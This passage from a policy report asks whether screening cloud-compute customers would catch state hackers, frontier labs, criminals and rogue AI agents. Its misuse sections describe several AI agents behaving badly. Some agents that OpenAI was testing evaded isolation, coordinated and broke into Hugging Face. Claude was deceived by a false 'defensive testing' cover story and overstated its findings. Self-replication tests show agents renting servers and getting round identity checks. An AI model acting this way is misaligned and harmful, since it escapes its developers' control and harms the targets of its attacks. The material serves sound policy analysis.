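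The link between rented compute and the models the PLA requests is also weaker than it first appears. DeepSeek reportedly trains its models in China. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. It made the request in May 2025, only a month after the chip restriction that the Financial Times linked to a rise in offshore training, so Alibaba had probably trained Qwen-32B before most of that rise. Alibaba's later models would be a better example of the link, if the PLA uses them.

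Both sides can be right, because they have different policies in mind. A government that wants to slow every Chinese model the PLA might adopt can reasonably treat Alibaba's rental as a security concern. The US rule of November 2026 takes this approach and covers any company headquartered in China. But a government looking for a secret military training run learns little from an Alibaba contract, since Alibaba has obvious commercial uses for the chips. Restricting a company's future compute also doesn't stop the PLA from using models the company has already published.

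### State operators with a commercial account

Some state operators use commercial AI tools and so need neither a cluster nor an open-weight model. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September it had detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations.

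The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks. They told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

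A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for them to verify its account.

Anthropic had already trained the model and supplied the computing power to run it. The operators needed only accounts, so a threshold on training compute would not have applied to them. Anthropic found them by monitoring how customers used its model and banned their accounts. The case shows that a state-backed group can prefer a foreign commercial service when it is the best tool available, despite the risk of surveillance. It doesn't show that Chinese intelligence lacks its own models.

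The evidence for other states is similar but smaller in scale. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that groups linked to Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as China, had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code. These groups were also customers of finished models.

The procurement evidence covers only China, where public databases let reporters count individual chips. It leaves open whether Russian, Iranian or North Korean state bodies rent AI compute at any scale. American sanctions forbid most dealings with Iran and North Korea, so a state body from either country would have to hide its identity to rent from an American provider.

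## Well-funded laboratories as known customers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so a screening scheme would find them among cloud companies' customers. Sceptics point out that these laboratories' names are already known, but outsiders know much less about how much compute each one has, and they usually learn what it has been training only when it announces a model.

### Which laboratories rent

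The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading developers. The figures include compute for research, training and running finished models. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the true figure falls within the range.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
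| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rental, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rental, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's own chips, probably with some rental |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's own chips |

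SpaceXAI is the former xAI. Epoch AI notes that before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48 percent of the compute used by the five developers in the table, so a rule that covered only rented compute would have missed about half of the total.

Oracle's contract to rent computing power to OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, each payment would cover the rental of about 856,000 H100s for a month.

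Some of the providers are also new. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). At the same price, the contract would pay for about 95,000 H100s running constantly for six years, nearly three times as many as a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need.

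The division between renters and owners may not last. Anthropic is planning its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Partners will find the sites, supply the power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. It has also taken on about $161 billion in equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, according to *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (Observer, 2026). Such a partner might count as a compute provider or only as a landlord, depending on who supplies the chips and how a rule defines the service. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI leased the campus in August, which raises the same question.

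### What it means for a laboratory to be known

Sceptics are right that the leading laboratories are already known customers, but the argument for oversight is mostly about knowing what they are training. A provider can know who its customer is without the government knowing, and even when both know, nobody outside the laboratory may know what it is training.

Commercial contracts give the provider a name. No cloud company reserves tens of thousands of chips for years without finding out who will pay. (The name may still be that of a front company or a reseller, but nobody suspects this of OpenAI.)

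Governments learn the names partly from documents written for investors. SpaceX named Anthropic because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to capefearadvisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Google's and Amazon's filings include their larger contracts with Anthropic only in totals. Nvidia told its shareholders that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI infers in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that this company was OpenAI. A privately held provider wouldn't normally have to publish even this much.

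The amount of compute is harder to find out. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its fleet, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Reported cloud spending in 2025 suggests a lower ratio, since Anthropic spent only about 42 percent as much as OpenAI. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. Still, the best public estimate of Anthropic's compute depends on a competitor's memo, and the top and bottom of Epoch AI's range differ by 875,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 26 clusters of 32,500.

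Even a long financial disclosure like Anthropic's prospectus reveals little about how a laboratory uses its chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, and reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.93 billion would pay for 42 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but a reader of the prospectus can't tell whether Anthropic did one such run in those six months or twenty.

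Oracle publicly named the model OpenAI had trained at its campus in Abilene, Texas, which Infobae identifies as Astra-6. Oracle was trying to reassure investors that it could pay for its building programme. The training was already over, so the announcement gave no advance warning.

Screening alone would not close this gap. A provider that also reported usage could add only the number of chip-hours and probably whether the customer was training or running a model. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently verify from its own records what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

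### What developers must already report

The EU AI Act and two state frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to report on themselves, whoever owns their chips. The EU AI Act applies to developers that put a model on the European market.

| Law | Training compute | Main reports | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Notice that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents | European Commission | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
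| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report before release; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The public; the state Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Safety incidents within 72 hours; from large developers, a statement of identity and ownership | The state Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

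The European notice can arrive earliest because, under Article 52 of the Act, the two weeks for giving notice begin when the developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, and developers normally plan their compute before they start training. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also low enough to cover a run that costs about $14 million. But a laboratory that never offers its model in Europe does not have to give notice.

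California's law requires developers to disclose more about safety than about compute. Brookings's list of what a transparency report must contain includes a model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results, but not the amount of compute. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature. This requirement covers unreleased models, though the developers assess the risk themselves. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state may share them with the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

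New York's disclosure statement comes closest to customer screening. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that a large developer must file the statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The developer must give its name, its contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners. From January 2027, the New York government will therefore have much of the information an identity check collects, without asking a cloud company for it.

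California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, which they define by revenue. California's threshold is $500 million a year, according to BillTrack50. New York planned to use compute but switched to revenue in the final version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Although revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford a compliance department, it is a poor measure of who can train a frontier model, because a new laboratory can spend a billion dollars of its investors' money before it sells anything.

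### Checking a developer's account against its bills

All three laws begin with the developer admitting that it has passed a threshold. A provider's records would let an official check.

Suppose a developer files nothing under SB 53. When the state's lawyers ask why, it says its latest model took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its provider's bills show 140 million chip-hours on a single cluster of H100s. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, that is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer's figure would be right only if the chips ran at 12 percent efficiency, and the developer would have to explain why it was so low.

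The check is much weaker near the threshold. If the bill is for 70 million chip-hours and the developer claims 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the two figures are consistent at an efficiency of 30 percent, which is quite believable. Bills can reveal that a developer understated its compute by a factor of three, but not by a quarter. Technical data on how heavily the chips were used would narrow the margin, if the provider keeps it.

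A developer's total compute is also harder to track when it has several suppliers. Anthropic has signed dozens of compute contracts, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, and Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work among different chips and clouds. The first stage of a training run normally needs fast connections and so stays with one provider. Later stages can happen elsewhere, but SB 53 counts them towards the same 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore pass the threshold on Google's and SpaceX's machines together while staying below it on each, and an official would need both companies' records to calculate the total.

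Using records this way is valuable because it makes a false statement risky, even if no laboratory is lying. Banks' reports to tax authorities serve a similar purpose, and most taxpayers whose income the banks report are honest. But the value depends on a law under which the statement matters. Developers have had no general federal duty to report training runs since the government revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it would currently have no developer's report to check against a provider's.

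### A laboratory that nobody has heard of

Officials could also use provider records to learn of a new developer before it publishes. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP counts as a frontier developer under California law, but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report any critical incident. If it releases nothing and has no incident, it may never have to tell the state that the model exists.

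Safe Superintelligence shows that such a business plan is realistic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-founded the company in 2024 and announced that it would sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Google's cloud division had agreed to sell it access to Google's AI chips. The company's name, founders and cloud provider were therefore public early on, but the size of its training runs was not. A usage report from Google could have given officials useful information about a laboratory they already knew of.

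A completely unknown laboratory is harder to imagine. It would need 32,500 H100s or their equivalent for 90 days, and its provider would certainly notice a $140 million order. Investors, job advertisements and rival bidders for scarce chips could also reveal its existence. A single rich backer could make fundraising unnecessary, and experienced engineers can keep quiet for a while, but having both is unusual.

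Outsiders watching the chip market would probably not detect the cluster. By King's figures, about 20 million H100-equivalents went on sale worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and this order would take 0.16 percent of them. Epoch AI concludes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories, which would leave plenty of other activity to hide the cluster. The cluster would draw about 47 megawatts, at roughly 1.45 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and network, but a satellite image of the building would not show who had rented the cluster.

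Two of the Chinese rentals come fairly close to being frontier-scale rentals by an unknown customer. INF Tech was obscure, but its cluster was too small to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP quickly. Datasection's cluster was large enough, and its filing didn't name the customer, but the customer was Tencent, one of the world's best-known technology companies. The Datasection case makes an unknown customer more plausible because it shows that a large rental can escape public notice, but it isn't an example of one.

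Cloud providers' customer records can miss models that a laboratory trains on its own chips. DeepSeek reportedly used its own chips to train the models that surprised many people outside China in January 2025.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so requiring those five to report would be a good start. But a secretive laboratory could choose a smaller company, and a rule that listed providers by name would have left out Volta in the week it signed with Anthropic. It would be better for the rule to cover any provider that rents out more than a set number of chips.

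### Providers with a stake in their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic. They also sell it compute, compete with it and use its models. Heim and colleagues warned that a provider in that position might be reluctant to report anything that could delay its customer's next model.

A cloud provider that owns no shares in a laboratory can still have a reason to protect it, because billions of dollars in revenue may depend on it. Anthropic's commitments to Google alone come to $111.1 billion through 2033, according to Observer, and analysts have questioned how heavily Oracle depends on OpenAI. Banning providers from investing in laboratories would therefore remove only part of their incentive to report dishonestly.

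Competition, however, gives a provider less reason to protect a customer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use this to compete with it. SpaceX trains its own models and would care little about a rival's regulatory troubles, although it would still want the rent. A false report would also have to match the invoices, which both companies' auditors can see. These checks make it harder to conceal a whole cluster, but they do little to stop a provider from reporting the right number of chip-hours and classifying a training run as something else. Heim and colleagues' proposals for outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection are more useful against that kind of misreporting.

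Another objection is that the rule favours developers that own their clusters. If Oracle must report on OpenAI while no outside company reports on Google DeepMind, the rule burdens younger companies and gives them a reason to buy their own chips. Heim and colleagues would treat internal supply as compute provision, so Google's data centre business would report on Google's laboratory. This would treat both kinds of developer equally on paper, but no separate company could contradict a developer that supplies itself. To get independent evidence about Google, Meta or SpaceX, officials would need inspectors or auditors with access to the machines.

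### What a name would have revealed about the Hugging Face attack

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the attack to agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

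An identity check would have correctly identified the customer as OpenAI, but this would not have helped, because OpenAI had valid documents and every compute provider already knew it. The size of the order would not have stood out either, since OpenAI rents huge numbers of chips for ordinary work. A report on training runs would not have covered what the agents did, because they were taking a test.

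A provider's records might have helped after the attack. Heim and colleagues say incident investigation is one of the main purposes of keeping such records. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the traffic came from rented servers, a log matching internet addresses to customers could have shortened that four-day gap. Stopping the attack while it was happening would have required someone to watch what the agents were doing, and OpenAI was much better placed to do that than the provider.

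The duty to report incidents fits this case better than a duty to identify customers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards as a reportable incident. If the break-in met the legal definition, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to tell the state, so the deadline would have been 4 August. Google would have had the same deadline if the agents had been its own and had run on its chips.

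## Criminals, terrorist groups and AI agents acting without authorisation

Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to rent a cluster of 32,500 chips. Sceptics say such groups have no use for a frontier training run, and the cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2025 and 2026 largely support them, because the offenders nearly always used a model that somebody else had trained. The sceptics' claim is weaker for biology, where a specialised model costs much less to train, and it may weaken further as training gets cheaper.

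### What such groups could spend

Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million to $280 million. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) put the whole cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $400,000 to $500,000. That sum would pay for less than half a percent of such a run, or for about three runs of 10^23 FLOP.

Ordinary criminals are not much closer to affording frontier-scale compute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who stole data from a company and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Even the higher sum is under 2 percent of the cost of the cheapest 10^26 run.

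A few non-state groups have had enough money to rent the chips for a frontier-scale run. *Caliphate in Decline* (Heißner, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) estimated that Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014, when it governed a large part of Iraq and Syria. In October 2025 the US Justice Department moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin from Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, whom it accuses of running scam compounds with forced labour. If the accusation is right, a criminal business had enough to pay for more than 50 such runs.

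Cost therefore rules out most non-state groups, but not all. A rich group would still need engineers who could keep tens of thousands of chips working together for three months, and a provider willing to reserve the chips. The resulting model would be roughly like those anyone can use for the price of a subscription, so it is unclear what the group would gain by training its own.

### Cheaper ways to get a capable model

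The easiest way to use an AI model is to open an account with a commercial developer, as the state-backed hacking group GTG-1002 did. The developer can usually see what the customer asks for, refuse some requests and close the account.

A group that wants to avoid this supervision can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines. Nobody can then ban the group from using it. To run a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the group would need at least 13 H100 chips, because the model fills 1,000 gigabytes and each chip holds 80. In practice that means two servers of eight chips, though smaller models fit on a single chip.

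Fine-tuning a published model is cheap, and it can also weaken the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Adjusting a model of 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 10^8 ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP,

which is about 14 hours on one H100.

| Route | Chips needed | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
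| Commercial account | None | Subscription or usage fees |
| Running a trillion-parameter open-weight model | 16 H100s | About $770 a day |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model as above | 1 H100 for 14 hours | About $27 |
| Training a specialised model with 10^23 FLOP | 33 H100s for 90 days | $140,000 |
| Training a frontier model with 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 H100s for 90 days | $140 million |

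None of the first four customers would stand out in a compute provider's records. A customer with 16 chips looks like any small start-up, and the one with a commercial account never appears in those records. Screening for frontier-scale training would not apply to the first two anyway, because Egan and Heim excluded compute for running finished models from their proposal and conceded that it would miss some small models.

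### What developers caught offenders using

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Some worked for governments and others for themselves. OpenAI found that they tended to add AI to their existing methods rather than invent new ones around it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a typical case. A network probably based in Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles, translate messages to victims, and forge passports and legal notices. It also used ChatGPT for office work, such as recording its workers' debts and fines. Criminals can do these things with an existing model, so they have no reason to train one.

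More technical crimes follow the same pattern. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, and a large extortion scheme that relied on Claude Code. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. If so, a hacker can become much more dangerous without using a better model or having his own.

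The largest fraud in Anthropic's 2026 report suggests how little compute such operations use. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

Suppose each message involved 2,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters for each token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the second figure is an assumption. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the two weeks of conversations would have taken about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for training, that is about 660 H100-hours. Running a model is often much less efficient than training it, but even at 10 percent, eight H100s could have handled all the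 conversations.

### Stolen access as a substitute for renting

Many of the hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report stole API keys instead of paying for the model. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, and the provider bills the customer for that use. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. He had 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

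Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters also broke into companies, found their AI keys, and switched their attacks to the victims' accounts. They used one key for about three weeks. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to get compute at the owner's expense, and that the owner's account hides the thief because the activity appears to come from the owner. An identity check on the account would have found a legitimate company.

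Other offenders gained access through middlemen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that pools many accounts behind one connection and scripts that register new accounts automatically. These tools let state-backed and criminal groups keep using commercial models after a developer bans one of their accounts.

The underground market offers better evidence that criminals seldom have their own models. Sellers have good reason to advertise an independent model, since no outside company could cut it off. The sellers of Xanthorox, a service for hackers, claimed to have one, but the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the service relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

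The Russian-speaking hacker who wanted up to $2.5 million for stolen data also attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He wanted a better model than the public could buy, and his stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but he failed.

### The few who rented machines

Some offenders did rent from cloud companies. Another French-speaking criminal used ten Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Anthropic does not describe any model training on these servers. The 2024 proposal's identity checks would have applied to him if he was not American, but its requirement to report model training would not have.

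In the only case where a freelance group clearly rented chips for training, a small Russia-based team tried to build a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets and detonate without a person's approval. The team wrote the software with Claude Code and trained models on a rented machine with graphics chips. One of the team's models, an image classifier, learned from Ukrainian combat footage to tell "enemy" from "friendly" targets.

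The project was about as alarming as anything in the report, and the team paid a provider for compute. But image classifiers of this kind are usually small enough to train on a few chips, and Anthropic refers to a single rented host without naming the provider. A screening rule would have reached the team only if it covered very small customers, and the team's members already used commercial virtual servers to hide their locations.

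Of the cases Anthropic has reported, the closest to one involving an armed non-state group comes from northern Yemen, where a group was working on a guided rocket and two types of longer-range missile. Anthropic did not name an organisation, but the Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen. The group used several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. It test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

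Claude blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through because the members hid their purpose and split the work across sessions. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Their difficulties were with a rocket, and nothing in the case suggests that they wanted to train a large model.

### What developers cannot see

These reports are biased because Anthropic finds people who misuse Claude and OpenAI finds people who misuse ChatGPT. A terrorist group that trained its own model, or ran an open-weight one on its own hardware, would not appear in either company's reports. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that it was only part of a wider picture.

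A consultant in Mali built a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models at the customer's premises, and Anthropic came across it only because the consultant used Claude to write code for it. Anthropic banned the consultant, which had no effect on the platform. The customer was a state, but a criminal group could run a local model in the same way.

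Google has somewhat broader evidence, because its analysts also draw on break-ins that its security subsidiary Mandiant investigates. In 2026 they found criminals planning to use a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. The exploit code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw. The analysts did not believe the model was Gemini but did not identify it, so it could have been a competitor's service or an open-weight model on the criminals' own machine.

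The reports therefore can't show how many offenders run open-weight models. Despite the bias, they are better evidence about whether offenders train frontier models, because several groups in them went to a lot of trouble to steal, pool or disguise access to commercial models. They would have had little reason to do this if they had a comparable model of their own. A group could still have trained one in secret, but it would have needed unusual wealth and a very large cluster that nobody noticed.

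### Biological models and the limits of laboratory skill

A small group is most likely to find training a model worthwhile in biology. A specialised biological model learns from one kind of data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and doesn't have to write code or hold a conversation, so it can be useful with far fewer parameters and much less training than a frontier model needs.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per letter. The company EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of its protein model ESM3.

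At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, Evo 2's final run would cost about $3 million to $6 million and ESM3's about half as much. A successful ransomware gang could afford either. Both runs are well above the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in Biden's 2023 order, but a group that wanted a biological weapon would have been very unlikely to report its run.

A group might not need to train such a model either. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's parameters, so anyone can download them. The institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for harm, but a user can train a published model further on other data. EvolutionaryScale was more cautious and published only a small version of ESM3.

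Turning a digital design into a working biological agent also takes a lot of laboratory work. The best experimental evidence on this work comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

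Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial is evidence about access to existing models. It does not test what a group could achieve by training a model, and with only nine successes it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. About 94 percent of the participants failed, with or without AI. This may be the trial's most useful result for the question of compute, because a novice group that spent $140,000 on a specialised model would still have to do the same laboratory work.

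The result may also be out of date, because the participants used models from mid-2025. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give the same assurance for its 2026 models and has restricted what they will do.

The people in Anthropic's five biological cases were all working scientists, several of them on state-supported research, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited that work to its weakest models, and the company thinks the help those models gave was mostly clerical. In another case, a platform serving dozens of researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

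One of the five did build a specialised tool, a system for generating and improving molecules based on animal venoms, with painkillers as a stated aim. Anthropic gives no figure for the compute used. The case shows that a researcher can combine a commercial language model with a specialised biological one, so the two routes are less separate than their difference in cost suggests. It also shows that the people most likely to benefit from a specialised model at present are those who already have the training and the laboratory to use it.

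A screening rule with a much lower threshold for biology would depend on customers admitting that their data were biological. Otherwise it would have to cover everyone who rents 33 chips for three months.

### How quickly a frontier run gets cheaper

Developers keep finding training methods that need less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or 5.3-fold if the halving time is five months.

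The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It assumes that the compute needed falls either 3-fold a year, which is close to the central estimate, or 6-fold a year, which is slightly beyond the fast end of the range.

| Years from now | FLOP, at 3-fold a year | Cost at $2 to $4 per chip-hour | FLOP, at 6-fold a year | Cost at $2 to $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140–280 million | 10^26 | $140–280 million |
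| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $47–93 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23–47 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16–31 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9–7.8 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.2–10.4 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.65–1.3 million |

After three years the run would take about 1,200 H100s for 90 days at the slower rate and about 150 at the faster one. Better chips would reduce the cost further. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two to two and a half years and rental prices follow, the $5.2 million run would cost around $2 million, which the Russian-speaking hacker could have paid with the proceeds of one successful extortion.

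These costs are for someone who knows the newest methods. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and a criminal group would probably lag behind them. The estimates are also based on how well a model predicts text, and the cost of a model that can find software flaws or plan an experiment may not fall at the same rate.

Any rule with a compute threshold becomes outdated as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls 3-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 that just covers a dangerous capability now would be three times too high to cover it next year. Egan and Heim want the government to revise the threshold regularly to keep up with training efficiency. To keep covering the same capability, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would subject more ordinary customers to the rule. A rule aimed at the frontier would instead need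 a rising threshold.

### The months before an open-weight model catches up

A group that waits for training to get cheaper will probably find that someone has published a suitable model first. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months, so a group that waited that long could download a comparable model for free. After the same four months, the cheapest 10^26 run, now $140 million, would still cost about $97 million if prices fell 3-fold a year, or about $77 million if they fell 6-fold.

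This is the best argument that terrorists and criminals don't need frontier training. The expense would make sense only if a group needed a capability too urgently to wait four months, and a 90-day training run would itself take three of those months. The group would also have to find the commercial versions unusable because of their safeguards or the risk of discovery.

The four-month lag is an average for general ability, and it could be longer for the capabilities that matter most. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, and an open-weight developer might not publish a model very good at hacking. But even with a two-year delay, the group would still pay at least $16 million at the slower rate of progress, or about $4 million at the faster one, for something it could eventually have for free. Training makes more sense for such a group if publication stops altogether.

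Non-state groups that download a model depend on another developer's large training run, and that developer may well rent its compute, as Alibaba reportedly does. Anthropic says Alibaba also copied from Claude through more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. Restricting the developer's compute might therefore delay the models that criminals can download, even though the criminals are not the cloud provider's customers.

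### AI agents that would need a machine

An AI agent acting without authorisation owns no hardware, so it would have to rent compute, steal it or get someone to supply it. It would need the compute to run copies of itself, not to train. Running a trillion-parameter model would cost about $770 a day at the prices given above. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on compute that OpenAI had supplied for a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether agents could copy themselves to new machines. Its paper *RepliBench* (2025) found that models could set up rented cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. Later that year, the institute reported success rates above 60 percent for two leading models on its self-replication tests, but cautioned that the tests were simplified and that a covert attempt was unlikely to succeed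 in real-world conditions.

Identity checks might therefore hinder an agent more than a human criminal, provided they cover small accounts, since a threshold at frontier scale would not affect an agent that wanted 16 chips. An agent could also avoid the checks by using an account that somebody else had opened. The Russian-speaking hacker ran an automated system that registered accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity verification and stored them for later use. Stolen API keys would be simpler still, but they would only let the agent use a developer's model and would not give it a machine to run its own copy.

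## Whether screening catches the target actors that do rent

Apart from the well-known American laboratories, the only target actors known to rent compute on a large scale are Chinese companies. Screening catches these companies only if the last three of the five conditions hold: a rule covers the provider, somebody identifies the customer, and the response hinders that customer. The US rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers nearly every large rental outside the United States, but it is much less certain to identify and stop the customers. That depends on honest answers from data centres and on the Commerce Department, which took 17 months to blacklist one company after inspecting it.

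### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little direct power over a data centre in another country, so the rule regulates the American chips inside it. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip sales.

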